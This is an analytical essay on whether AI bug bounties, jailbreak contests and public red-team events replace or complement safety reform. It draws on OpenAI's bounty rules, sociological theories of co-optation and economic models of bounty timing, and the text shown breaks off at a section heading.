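# Do AI bug bounties, jailbreak contests and public red-team events replace safety reform?

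## What permitted testing is and what it could replace

Permitted testing is when outsiders try to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail, with the developer's consent and under its rules. Companies that build AI systems often invite this testing, and they decide which systems people may attack, which faults count, and what happens to the findings.

The most common form of permitted testing is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report faults that meet published conditions. Software firms use bug bounties mostly to find security holes, such as a flaw that lets a stranger read another user's files. A safety bounty extends the offer to harmful model behaviour or misuse. *AI Safety Bounties*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote in the first half of 2023, distinguishes safety testers, who try to draw bad behaviour out of the model itself,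 from security testers, who attack the infrastructure around it.

Other forms of permitted testing are run as contests or public events. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse, and a jailbreak contest is a timed competition with prizes for jailbreaking models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, described one with $300,000 in prize money. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary. Companies do this with their own staff, while at a public red-team event, often part of a conference such as the hacker convention DEF CON, members of the public do it together.

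Some critics say permitted testing takes the place of safety reform, while defenders say it exposes faults and makes reform more likely. Safety reform here means a lasting change in how companies build and release AI systems, or in how others inspect and regulate them, beyond the repair of one fault. Substitution means that permitted testing leads to less safety reform than there would have been without it, and complementarity means that it leads to more.

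### How the idea came over from software

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether existing software bounties were likely to extend to AI, and whether AI vendors should offer their own for AI-specific attacks. They also asked whether governments, charities or philanthropists might pay where vendors would not or could not. Under a neighbouring heading, they asked what the equivalent of "patching" software is for an AI system, which has proved a more awkward question.

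Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties". They argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for bias and safety problems and report them, so broad scrutiny was rare and much of the work fell to journalists and civil society groups. A programme would have to settle questions including how much to pay for faults of different severity, how to judge submissions, how to disclose faults in good time and how to handle fixes. They thought a bounty might sometimes be worth paying even when no fix was ready, because accurate documentation helps users. They also warned that bounties were not enough to ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair.

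Rethink Priorities thought safety bounties were worth trying, at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme, but was not confident that they would stay beneficial as models grew more capable. In its preferred design, a third party would define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, pay people who showed that a model crossed them, and by default publish whatever was safe to publish. Several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now run broadly similar programmes, though those two set their own terms.

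### From a report to a fix

Under OpenAI's published procedure for reporting security holes in its products, the company decides in advance what counts by listing the systems and faults in scope. A tester who finds a hole decides whether to report it. If she does, she writes it up and submits it through Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts the programme.

Under its policy on reports of security flaws, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then triages reports, deciding which are valid and how serious they are. Under a version of OpenAI's bounty rules that predates its safety bounty, most findings get an initial priority rating from a scale that Bugcrowd maintains. OpenAI may then change both the priority and the reward at its "sole discretion", but it must give the tester a detailed explanation if it downgrades a finding.

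The next steps, payment and repair, are separate decisions. Rethink Priorities quotes a description of ordinary bug bounties by HackerOne, another platform, in which the company pays once its developers have reviewed and confirmed the bug. A payment therefore shows that somebody found a real fault, but the repair may come later. OpenAI commits to repairing validated faults "in a timely manner", which sets no deadline. It credits the first person to report a fault that leads to a change in code or configuration.

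Publication is the last step, and the tester must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. This is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which testers report a fault privately first and publish it only after a fix or an agreed delay. In return, the tester gets safe harbour, a promise that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. OpenAI can enter flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, but it generally does so only for software it distributes, so repairs to faults on its servers may leave little public record.

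So the tester decides whether to report, and the company decides nearly everything after that. OpenAI's own policy for flaws it finds in other firms' software allows it to publish without the vendor's permission if the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action or has not acted with appropriate diligence. A tester who published a flaw in OpenAI's systems without permission on the same grounds would break the bounty's rules.

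In the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced in March, a safety team and a security team share the triage of reports about harmful behaviour and may move a report from one programme to the other. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, and the company again has discretion over rewards. OpenAI will consider paying for flaws outside its listed categories if the tester has found a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

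That last condition matters a good deal to the dispute. Under its older security rules, OpenAI excluded model safety issues on the grounds that they are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. This raises the 2018 question about patching again. Bounties are designed to end in a repair, and a fault that is fixed by training the model differently doesn't obviously fit that process.

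### Four levels of safety reform

Safety reform begins when a company or government changes something that will outlast a particular fault, so fixing one fault does not count. Reform happens at four levels.

1. Repair of a class of faults. Engineers treat one report as a sample and go looking for its relatives. Rethink Priorities cites a case from Google's Chrome browser, where one contestant's exploit led to a full review of a part of the code and the discovery of several more vulnerabilities.
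2. Change in training or release decisions. The company trains its models differently, holds one back, or raises the standard that a model must meet before launch.
3. Rights of access and publication for outsiders. Testers can examine a system in depth, or publish what they find, on terms that the company cannot withdraw when the findings become inconvenient.
4. Binding law. Legislators impose duties on developers, including developers that never invited anybody to test anything.

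A company can carry out the first two kinds of reform without giving up any discretion. Rights for outsiders and binding law take some of that discretion away, which is a reason to expect companies to resist them more.

One programme can also have different effects at different levels. Rethink Priorities, drawing on conversations with people who do this sort of testing, thought a single submission was unlikely to make a system much safer, but expected a large number of them to show which kinds of attack were common, so that developers could build defences against each kind as a whole. This is a good argument about classes of faults, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders gain a right to publish.

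### What a bounty might replace

The charge of substitution bundles together four claims, each with its own mechanism and its own rival.

One claim is that bounties replace a company's own testing before release. Outsiders are cheap because the company pays only for valid findings, but most of them test products already in use. A manager with a launch date to meet might rely on them to find faults that an internal team would have caught before release, leaving users at risk in the meantime. The rival claim is that outsiders find faults insiders miss, which gives the internal team more to test next time. Rethink Priorities argued that a larger and more varied group finds different faults, and that bounty hunters mostly avoid the conflicts of interest salaried testers have. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) wrote that bounties "do not shift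 the burden from AI developers", who should also put more resources into finding faults before release. That is clear about what developers should do, but a company can still adopt a bounty without putting more resources into its own testing.

Outside testing can be part of the testing before release, as when Anthropic gave outsiders early access to a safeguard system before deploying it publicly. OpenAI presents its security bounty as an addition to internal work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes the bounty as complementing a unit where engineers use the company's models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes. That description doesn't show whether OpenAI would have done more internal work without the bounty.

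Critics and defenders come closest to describing the same fact in the claim about open publication. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues suggested that users who could be paid for reporting problems directly to the developer might do so "instead of seeking recourse in the court of public opinion". They meant this as an advantage, where a critic would see a drawback, and added in a footnote that recourse to the public is also appropriate in some cases. Rethink Priorities listed the same effect as a risk, because the public loses a warning when people privately submit a jailbreak they would otherwise have posted online. One of the people it consulted argued that the very public failures of Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, did very little harm and got policymakers interested. Anthropic says one purpose of its safety bounty is to encourage people to use one central, legitimate channel to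 report jailbreaks that are already public.

Defenders can answer that bounties also attract people who would otherwise never have looked for faults, or would have sold what they found, and that coordinated disclosure eventually puts more faults on the public record, after the danger has passed. Rethink Priorities also argued that a bounty open to strangers is one of the likelier ways of finding faults to end in publication, because hired auditors and red teams work under contract and have personal ties to the company. The public probably hears less when a bounty replaces a post on social media, but may hear more when it replaces a confidential audit.

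A third worry is pre-emption, in which voluntary action by firms makes binding regulation less likely or weaker. A visible bounty could have this effect if legislators or voters took it as a sign that the industry had the problem in hand. The early proposals did not intend this. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that private auditing, a related mechanism, should complement government regulation rather than replace it, and Avin and colleagues held that their whole set of mechanisms would enable "targeted and effective regulation". The opposing claim is that testing gives lawmakers evidence. Rethink Priorities expected demonstrations of failure to help persuade policymakers to take AI risk seriously. But legislators cannot act on demonstrations that stay in a company's files, so this defence is much weaker to the extent that bounties keep faults private. Whether bounties help or hinder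 regulation therefore depends partly on whether their findings are published.

Finally, bounties might co-opt the people who would otherwise press for change, which means absorbing critics or their demands into an organisation while leaving its main decisions unchanged. A researcher who earns her living from a company's rewards, hopes for a job there and has agreed to keep its secrets may be less willing to criticise it publicly. Rethink Priorities counted recruitment through bounties as a benefit, since they identify talented testers who can go on to work at auditors or in red teams. The complementarity claim is that the same testers become more effective advocates, because they know the systems at first hand and officials have reason to listen to them.

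### Why counts cannot settle it

Whether bounties substitute for reform or complement it depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a company opens a safety bounty in spring and delays a risky model in autumn. The bounty may have caused the delay by turning up a serious fault. A scandal the previous winter may have caused both. Or the bounty may have reassured the board enough that the company delayed the model instead of cancelling it. The timing fits all three explanations. Comparing companies with and without bounties has a similar problem, because a careful company may be more likely both to open a bounty and to reform, even if neither step affects the other.

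The figures that companies can most easily publish, numbers of reports and sums paid, do not help with this. More reports may mean a worse product, a wider scope, or more people looking. Prize money affects how many people look, and Rethink Priorities estimated that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 offered. A large number of entries also does not mean that the developer learned much. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that none of the entries had given OpenAI's researchers a valuable update, and mainly blamed mistakes in how the contest was set up.

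Payments are an even worse measure, because the company sets the price. Help Net Security reported that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings. At the new rates, total payments would rise even if testers found only the same faults as before. OpenAI also agreed to top up bounties awarded in the previous 30 days where the new ranges would have paid more, which meant extra spending on faults it already knew about.

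Better evidence would compare outcomes with and without a programme, and each claim needs a different comparison. For a company's own testing, researchers would compare the staff and time spent before release with and without a bounty. For publication, they would compare what testers do with their findings now with what they did before anyone offered to pay for them. Researchers can study demand for law by experiment, telling some people about a voluntary programme and others nothing, then asking both groups what they want from legislators. Absorption is the hardest of the four to study, because researchers would have to follow testers for years alongside similar people who never took part, and those who accept a company's invitation may have been less inclined to fight it in the first place.

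## Theories of co-optation and the safety valve

Sociologists have long studied what happens when an organisation invites its critics in. The classic studies deal with government agencies, courts, protest movements and audited firms, so applying them to AI testers is an analogy. It can suggest what to look for, but it can't show that any tester has been co-opted. Two works come closer to the subject, though neither is about paying outsiders to find flaws in language models. Söderberg and Maxigas (2022), in *Resistance to the Current*, traced how industry takes up hackers' inventions and ideals, a process they call recuperation. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed people responsible for ethics inside technology companies.

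### Sharing power or only its burdens

Philip Selznick gave co-optation its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. He defined it as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. Congress had created the TVA in 1933 to build dams, control floods and generate electricity in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders promised to work through local institutions rather than rule from Washington, and Selznick asked what this "grass roots" doctrine did for the agency.

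Co-optation does not always give outsiders real power. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a public role because it needs to look legitimate or reach people it otherwise could not. The outsiders share the work and the public responsibility, but not the power to decide. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had this relationship with county farmers' associations, which helped it test fertilisers. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives up real power to outsiders who are strong enough to threaten it, usually without saying so. The TVA handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers. The colleges' allies inside the agency then pushed it to buy less land for public use around its reservoirs and to side against other federal farm agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers.

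Most AI testers look more like the farmers than the colleges. They do useful work, and the company can tell the public that independent people have examined its model, but no tester can hold up a release. An outside body might be in the colleges' position if it controlled something the company badly needed, such as a large contract or a government's approval.

Selznick's worry about who benefits has some statistical support. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analysed five years of performance data from 500 organisations and argued that members of a public body's network can bias its actions towards its more advantaged clients. If AI testers have a similar effect, a company might get better at fixing the faults they care about while neglecting people who never submit reports. Historians also dispute Selznick's account of the TVA. *Power Plays* reanalyses the agency's early years and explains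 them through New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination".

Co-optation can also backfire on the organisation doing it. *New Organizational Leadership* examines how states and international organisations enlist campaign groups and private standard-setters, and discusses Selznick's point that leadership can pass to the organisation they enlist. An AI company would run this risk if it depended on one outside group for tests it could not do itself. The risk is much lower with thousands of freelancers, because the company can replace any of them.

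In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American groups that challenged the powerful between 1800 and 1945, and scored each on two outcomes. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and new advantages if those people got what the group had demanded. Twenty groups won both, 22 won neither, and six won new advantages without acceptance. The other five won acceptance without new advantages, which Gamson called co-optation.

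Only 5 of the 25 groups in Gamson's study that won acceptance gained nothing else. This counts against the idea that critics usually settle for recognition, but Gamson studied organised groups with demands and spokesmen, and most AI testers have neither.

His distinction is still useful. An invitation to a private testing programme is a form of acceptance, and so is being named on a page of thanks. A rule that outsiders must examine a model before release would be a new advantage. Payment is harder to classify. It benefits the tester, but safety critics usually claim to speak for users or the public, who gain nothing from the tester's fee unless the company fixes something.

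### When the critic's aim changes

The idea of a social safety valve is most closely associated with Lewis Coser, who argued in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) that societies have ways of channelling discontent without changing the relationship that caused it. Safety-valve institutions do this by giving people a substitute target for their hostility and a means of letting it out. People's goal then shifts from fixing the situation that made them angry to relieving the tension it caused.

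Coser did not think this worked very well, even for the people in charge, because the relationship fails to adapt when conditions change and the discontented get only partial or momentary relief. He also hypothesized that the need for safety valves rises with the rigidity of a social structure, meaning how far it stops people from pressing their claims directly.

Coser distinguished realistic from nonrealistic conflict to tell bargaining from venting. In a realistic conflict, people want a specific result and direct their efforts at whoever seems to be blocking it. They will change their methods or stop fighting if another way of getting the result works better. In a nonrealistic conflict, people want to release tension, so any suitable opponent will do.

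Someone who reports a fault to an AI company, asks for a repair and complains when none comes is in what Coser calls a realistic conflict, and the bounty gives her an easier way to pursue it. If she instead enters a jailbreak contest to vent frustration with the AI industry, collects a prize and never asks what happened to the fault, she is closer to his nonrealistic case. One possible test is whether she would be just as satisfied if the organisers substituted another company's model.

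The safety-valve theory also assumes that participants have a grievance to release. Many people probably enter contests for the money or because they like puzzles, and had no grievance before they entered. A company may learn something from their entries, but those entries cannot show that a contest reduced discontent. To show that, a researcher would have to find people who were already angry and track what they did next.

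Coser's book also contains much of the case that these programs complement reform. He argued that flexible groups, which allow direct conflict, can remove the sources of dissatisfaction, and that their disputes tend to stay limited to "the facts of the case" because old grievances have not piled up. Rigid groups, which suppress conflict, lose a useful warning and risk a catastrophic breakdown. A bounty that leads engineers to change the product is much closer to the direct conflict Coser describes in flexible groups than to a safety valve.

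A lot therefore depends on whether people can raise their actual complaint through a programme. Suppose a tester thinks a company released its model too early. The bounty form has a place for examples of harmful answers but not for an objection to the release date. She can spend months submitting examples, and the company may fix every one, without anyone having to consider her objection. In Coser's terms, the harmful answers have become a substitute object.

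### One jailbreaker in four stages

*A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) proposes a series of steps by which a movement is gradually absorbed. Its case is US community mediation, in which local people help neighbours settle disputes without a court. The movement arose in the late 1970s among people who found the justice system costly, slow and unresponsive, and its advocates also cared about social justice and local control. Over the next 25 years it became more institutionalised, and the court system co-opted it to varying degrees.

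The model has four stages, each with several steps. First, the movement and the authorities start to deal with each other. The authorities then take over the movement's language and techniques, and later absorb its people and change its goals. Finally, formal rules settle the new arrangement, and activists have to decide how to respond. Coy and Hedeen thought scholars of other movements might find all or part of the model useful.

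An imagined case shows how this might apply to AI. Ana, a jailbreaker who posts her findings publicly, demands that no company release a powerful model until outsiders have tested it and had the chance to delay its release.

1. Engagement. An AI company answers Ana's posts and invites her to a private testing programme. She accepts because she will see models earlier and engineers will read her reports. Neither side has given anything up yet, and both may gain.
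2. Borrowed language and techniques. The company builds Ana's methods into its automated tests, which makes its models safer. It also starts to advertise "independent testing before release". Ana had used that phrase for testing that could delay a launch, while the company uses it for testing that it arranges and can ignore.
3. Absorption of people and goals. Ana signs a paid contract with a confidentiality clause. She gets to know the safety team, and when something worries her she calls them instead of posting. After a year her demand has become that the company should fix the worst faults before launch. She no longer mentions delay.
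4. Rules. The company publishes a standard scope, a scale of severity and a table of payments. New testers learn from these what counts as a fault. Officials begin to cite the programme as an example of adequate outside testing, and Ana's original demand now sounds extreme.

Ana does not have to move from one stage to the next. She could refuse the contract unless it let her publish after 90 days, or publicly object to the company's use of her phrase. She could keep another source of income so that losing the contract would not ruin her, or join the people writing the rules. Even at the last stage, she could leave and start a rival organisation.

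The example could also end in success. Suppose that in the second year the company gave outside testers the power to delay a release. An observer watching only the first three stages would have seen the same invitation, borrowed language, contract and private phone calls. Ana would have become quieter in both versions, though she would have got what she wanted only in this one.

Community mediation can be read in the same two ways. Hedeen's *The Evolution and Evaluation of Community Mediation* (2004) called the field remarkable and gave an estimate of 100,000 conflicts handled each year, mainly by highly trained volunteers. That record is impressive if the main goal was to send more disputes to mediation, but it is much weaker evidence that communities control how they settle their disputes. A bounty programme could similarly fix thousands of faults without giving outsiders any say over releases.

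Alexa Trumpy's *Subject to Negotiation* (2008) applies the idea of co-optation to companies, treating it as a corporate target's ability to bring a challenger's interests into line with its own goals. By that definition, working with a company or taking its money is not enough to show co-optation. A researcher would have to show that the challenger now wants something different, and that the change suits the company. In Ana's case, the researcher would compare her old posts demanding the power to delay a release with what she asks for after a year under contract. The comparison should also include any change in the company's position, since a negotiation can shift both sides.

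Such programs can also take up critics' time without changing their minds. Chatterji and Listokin, in *Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, argued that American progressives had become fixated on corporate social responsibility and should pursue effective reform instead. They described how unions, after failing to organise Wal-Mart's workers, turned to public campaigns for a more responsible Wal-Mart. One of these, Wal-Mart Watch, had a budget of $5 million a year. People who hunt for jailbreaks might likewise have spent that time pressing for legislation. But reform loses their time only if they would otherwise have given it, and many would probably have been looking for flaws in other systems.

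### How a check becomes a ritual

A company can run an ineffective testing programme without absorbing any critics and without anybody lying. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting departments and procedures that society has come to regard as signs of good management, whether or not these improve the work. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, managers keep both but loosen the connection between them, a practice known as decoupling.

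Decoupling lasts because people avoid looking too closely. Managers assume that colleagues are acting in good faith, and they measure activity instead of results. Meyer and Rowan observed that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, in the sense that treatment is what a hospital can readily show. An AI company could similarly process reports rather than make models safer. Its triage staff would work hard, its release team would keep to schedule, and its annual count of valid reports would be accurate, but the reports would have no way to affect a release.

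*Owning Ethics* found a related problem inside technology companies. The staff responsible for ethics worked within their industry's assumptions, including its faith in technical solutions and markets, and those assumptions shaped what they could treat as an ethical problem. OpenAI's safety bounty may have a similar effect on testers. OpenAI considers reports outside the listed categories only if they include discrete steps for a repair, so testers may learn to submit only the kinds of complaint it will accept.

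In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined how auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often cannot judge the quality of teaching or medicine directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation responds by producing records that auditors can check, and everybody gets some reassurance from the result. When a scandal shows that the checks failed, people usually demand more checks, so the failure seldom discredits auditing.

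Power described two ways auditing goes wrong. In decoupling, a special unit deals with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In what he called colonisation, the audit distorts the organisation's core work because people neglect whatever the auditors do not measure. For an AI company, colonisation might mean training models to resist the kinds of attack that win bounties, while paying less attention to harms that build up over months of conversation and do not fit in a single report. A simple count of reforms would include this lasting change in how the company builds its models, even though users might be no safer.

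AI red teaming has already faced criticism as a ritual. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) accepted that companies might use red teaming effectively behind closed doors, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre. Their criticism concerns what people claim red teaming can do, so a company could answer it by making more modest claims.

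### How an outlet can add to the pressure

Practices that a company adopts for appearances can still change the company. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large firms from 1993 to 2009. Firms that activists targeted repeatedly tended to adopt devices for managing social issues, mainly to defend themselves. These devices also gave independent monitors more influence and made the firms more accountable, and the firms then became more receptive to later challenges.

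This is the most direct challenge to the decoupling argument, because the same motive leads to the opposite result. The mechanism carries over to bounties fairly easily. Once a company has promised to fix valid faults, testers can point to the promise if it fails to do so. The people it hired to run the programme also look ineffective if nobody acts on the reports. Still, a firm can accept small requests while resisting large ones, and firms that were going to soften anyway may have been more willing to adopt the devices.

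In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could plausibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation stops hearing their complaints. Loyalty can keep them there long enough to be heard.

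A bounty makes it easier for a tester to complain by giving her somewhere to send her complaint, a promise of a reply, some legal protection and perhaps a payment. It may also weaken her complaint, because she has agreed not to publish without permission and could lose a reward if she walks away. The number of complaints could therefore rise while each one puts less pressure on the company. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly a company repairs similar faults reported by testers who are free to publish and by testers who are not.

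Hirschman also described how an organisation can weaken dissent from within. He discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. They became accepted dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it, while the officials could feel that they had done their duty by saying it. A tester whom a company always invites and thanks but never heeds would be in much the same position.

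Other research suggests that insiders do better when some critics stay outside. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines traced the funding of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Outside funding for moderate groups rose as more radical ones became prominent, which suggested to Haines that donors were backing the moderates partly in response to the radicals. By analogy, testers inside a programme may get better terms because others post jailbreaks without permission. If so, a programme that attracted every jailbreaker would weaken its own testers' bargaining position.

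Outside pressure may also help one company's good practice spread. Schneiberg (2013) developed the idea that anti-corporate movements create the political conditions in which new forms of organisation spread, as groups copy and learn from one another. If one AI company gave its testers a firm right to publish, its rivals might copy the term because it works well, but they would have more reason to if campaigners and journalists kept asking why they hadn't.

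Fishman and Everson questioned the common assumption that movements win major concessions mainly through disruption, and argued that "conversation" matters where the conditions for it exist. Testers may therefore influence a company through private discussion even when there are no public disputes. But that influence is hard to see, and outsiders have to rely on accounts from the company and the people it pays.

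*A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argued that movements can change government policy by targeting the corporate and institutional opponents of a reform instead of the politicians who vote on it. An AI company that already pays for outside testing has less to lose from a law requiring it, and might even want its competitors to bear the same cost. Formal models of pre-emption cover the opposite possibility, that the voluntary step removes the demand for a law.

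Erik Olin Wright argued in *Symbiotic Transformation* (2009) that advances in popular power within capitalism are most stable when they also solve a real problem for elites. Gains won against elite interests tend to disappear when mobilisation fades. By this reasoning, bounties should last, because they find faults cheaply for the companies that pay for them. A right to publish embarrassing findings is much less secure, since a company might grant it during a scandal and withdraw it two years later, when fewer people are watching.

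### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

Co-optation is easy to allege and hard to refute because critics can object whatever a company does. If it keeps outsiders away, they can call it secretive, and if it lets them in, they can say it has co-opted them. They can also call low payments exploitation and high payments bribery. Defenders can make their own case just as impossible to disprove by crediting bounties for every reform and claiming that any failure would have been worse without them.

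Gamson's method can help test the charge of co-optation because it scores acceptance separately from results. Before looking at what happened, a researcher would write down what the critics wanted and which changes would count as getting it. If outsiders' findings caused a company to change its rules for releasing models, that would be evidence against co-optation. The answer may also vary by issue. Coy and Hedeen described degrees and dimensions of co-optation, and a company could respond well to reports of faults while keeping full control over publication.

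Six observations would help to separate the accounts.

| What to observe | If outlets absorb or vent criticism | If outlets add to reform |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Testers need permission, even for faults the company has left alone | Testers may publish after a set delay, whether or not a repair has come |
| Scope after criticism | It stays the same, or widens only to faults that are easy to fix | It widens to the subjects that critics raised |
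| Former critics | They go quiet about the company that pays them | They keep criticising it and use what they have learned |
| Effect of a report | The company fixes one fault, and similar ones appear in the next model | Engineers change training or testing, and the whole class becomes rarer |
| Testers' aims | The reward satisfies them, and any company's model would do | They ask about the repair and press harder if it doesn't come |
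| The company's position on law | It cites the programme as a reason not to legislate | It supports a duty on all developers to permit testing, or stops opposing one |

Some of these have innocent explanations. A company may keep a jailbreak secret because publishing it would help someone do serious harm. That reason is much weaker for faults the company has fully repaired and for findings that were never dangerous, so those are the ones to check. If they also stay confidential for years, danger does not explain the secrecy. A company may also widen a program's scope to match a competitor. A wider scope is stronger evidence of reform when the new categories follow soon after public criticism and cover the same subjects.

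Silence is the hardest sign of co-optation to interpret. A former critic may have stopped posting because of her contract, but she may also have won the argument, changed her mind or stopped for personal reasons. Comparing what she writes about different companies would narrow down the reason. The contract is a likely cause if she still criticises her client's rivals for practices the client shares, but probably not if she has stopped writing about AI altogether.

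## Economic models of bounties and of voluntary self-regulation

A bounty can change how much a company tests without co-opting anybody. If outsiders will be looking for faults after release, the company may decide that another month of its own testing is no longer worth the delay. Economists have modelled this decision, and a similar one in which a firm restrains itself just enough to avoid legislation. Their models show how ordinary profit-seeking could lead to either kind of substitution. They don't establish how often it does, because that depends on quantities such as an attacker's gain, which a company can't look up in its records.

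### The race after release

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software vendor that decides when to release a product and how much to pay for the flaws left in it. The journal *Production and Operations Management* published a revised version in 2026.

The vendor moves first, choosing a release date and posting two bounties, one for severe flaws and one for minor ones. Each extra week of testing lowers the chance that a flaw remains, but by less than the week before, and a later release earns less money. Hackers then see the date and the bounties and decide how hard to search. Expert ethical hackers mostly look for severe flaws and less skilled ones for minor flaws, while malicious hackers want only severe ones. Only the first hacker to find a severe flaw is rewarded for it. An ethical hacker gets the bounty and a better reputation, and a malicious hacker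 gets whatever the flaw is worth to a criminal.

In the main version of the model, each expert's search effort is

K × (r + p) / [c × (n + m)]

where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains, r is the value of the reputation gained, p is the bounty and c is the cost of searching. There are n experts and m attackers. A larger reward makes each expert search harder, while a more crowded race makes each one search less. The best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the vendor's loss from an attack, the attackers' gain and the chance that a flaw remains. It falls as reputation becomes more valuable, since experts will then work for less money.

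A bounty increases the vendor's profit in two ways. First, it makes ethical hackers search harder, so they are more likely to find a flaw before attackers do. The vendor thus trades some of its risk of a very expensive attack for a payment whose size it controls.

The second is control over disclosure. Without a bounty, an ethical hacker might publish a severe flaw before the vendor is ready, costing the vendor some fraction of what an attack would. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that everyone who joins the programme follows its disclosure rules, which removes this cost. The threat of publication makes a bounty more valuable, but a bounty would raise profit even without that threat.

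The threat of publication also affects how long the vendor tests. Without a bounty, the vendor's best release date is later when unauthorised publication would harm it more. The model therefore gives some support to critics who worry about lost publicity, because fear of embarrassment makes the vendor test for longer and the bounty removes that fear.

For private programmes, where the vendor chooses whom to invite, the best number of experts is always smaller than the number of attackers. With ten expected attackers, the formula gives about five experts. Inviting more would reduce each expert's chance of winning, and so her effort. This result is in tension with Rethink Priorities' argument that a larger and more varied group finds different faults. The model has little room for variety, since its experts are identical and race to find the same flaw.

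### Earlier release, and its conditions

In the model, the vendor's best release date is earlier with a feasible bounty than without a bounty. A bounty is feasible when the vendor wants to pay a positive amount and both ethical hackers and attackers have some chance of finding a severe flaw first.

The reason is that a bounty is worth most when flaws are likely to remain. The extra profit from winning more races for severe flaws is proportional to K² × p². As testing continues, K falls, and so do the bounty the vendor wants to offer and the extra profit from it. A vendor that offers a bounty can therefore increase its profit by releasing earlier than would have been best without one.

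In the 2024 version, Gal-Or and colleagues wrote that such a vendor "will definitely release the software earlier". They are much more careful in the published version, where they describe the result as conditional within their baseline model, not as a claim that bounties broadly replace internal assurance (the testing and review a company does before release). The effect can shrink or disappear if the company is slow to check reports, cannot deploy repairs safely and quickly, or loses little by delaying. The baseline model leaves out the queues and backlogs that might cause such problems.

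They conclude that bounties and internal assurance are "complementary in levels". A company can do a great deal of both, and a bounty works better when the company also has engineers who can fix what testers find. But a bounty can still replace some internal testing. The same company might test for 12 weeks when it would have tested for 16 without the bounty.

The model also measures success by the vendor's profit. Gal-Or and colleagues say a full account of welfare would have to include what users lose while a flaw stays secret and what they could gain from an earlier warning. To limit secrecy, they suggest disclosure deadlines, fuller publication after a repair, and requirements tied to how quickly companies fix flaws.

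### Five weeks earlier

A simpler calculation illustrates how the timing effect could reach users. Its numbers are invented, and it leaves out the cost of the bounty.

Suppose each week of delay costs a vendor 1 unit of money. After t weeks of testing, a severe flaw remains with probability 0.5·exp(−t/10), which starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth each week. A remaining flaw costs the vendor L on average. The vendor should keep testing until another week would reduce its expected loss by only 1 unit, so the best release time is 10·ln(L/20) weeks.

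If L is 100 without a bounty, the vendor releases in week 16.1, with a 10% chance that a severe flaw remains. If a bounty cuts L to 60, the vendor releases in week 11.0, and that chance rises to 16.7%.

Whether users are worse off depends on why L fell. Assume that without a bounty, attackers exploit every severe flaw that remains. If all of the fall comes from 40% fewer exploits, the chance of exploitation stays at 10% and users get the product five weeks sooner. If half of the fall comes from fewer exploits and half from controlled disclosure, the chance rises to 13.3%.

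| Case | Release week | Chance a severe flaw remains | Chance of exploitation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No bounty | 16.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Bounty prevents 40% of exploits | 11.0 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Bounty prevents 20% of exploits and also reduces bad publicity | 11.0 | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Bounty prevents 40% of exploits and the vendor keeps its original date | 16.1 | 10% | 6% |

The second row balances exactly because each week of testing on this curve removes the same share of the remaining risk. With the bounty, users would end up safer despite the earlier release if early weeks removed a larger share than later ones, and less safe if later weeks removed the larger share.

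The last row shows what a company gives up when it uses the benefit of a bounty to release its product earlier. Keeping the original date would have reduced the chance of exploitation from 10% to 6%. An earlier release can still be better for society, because people value having the product sooner. Gal-Or and colleagues cite Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), who found that selling buggier software and patching it later may be socially optimal, but this requires that someone be able to patch it.

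### When hackers can change sides

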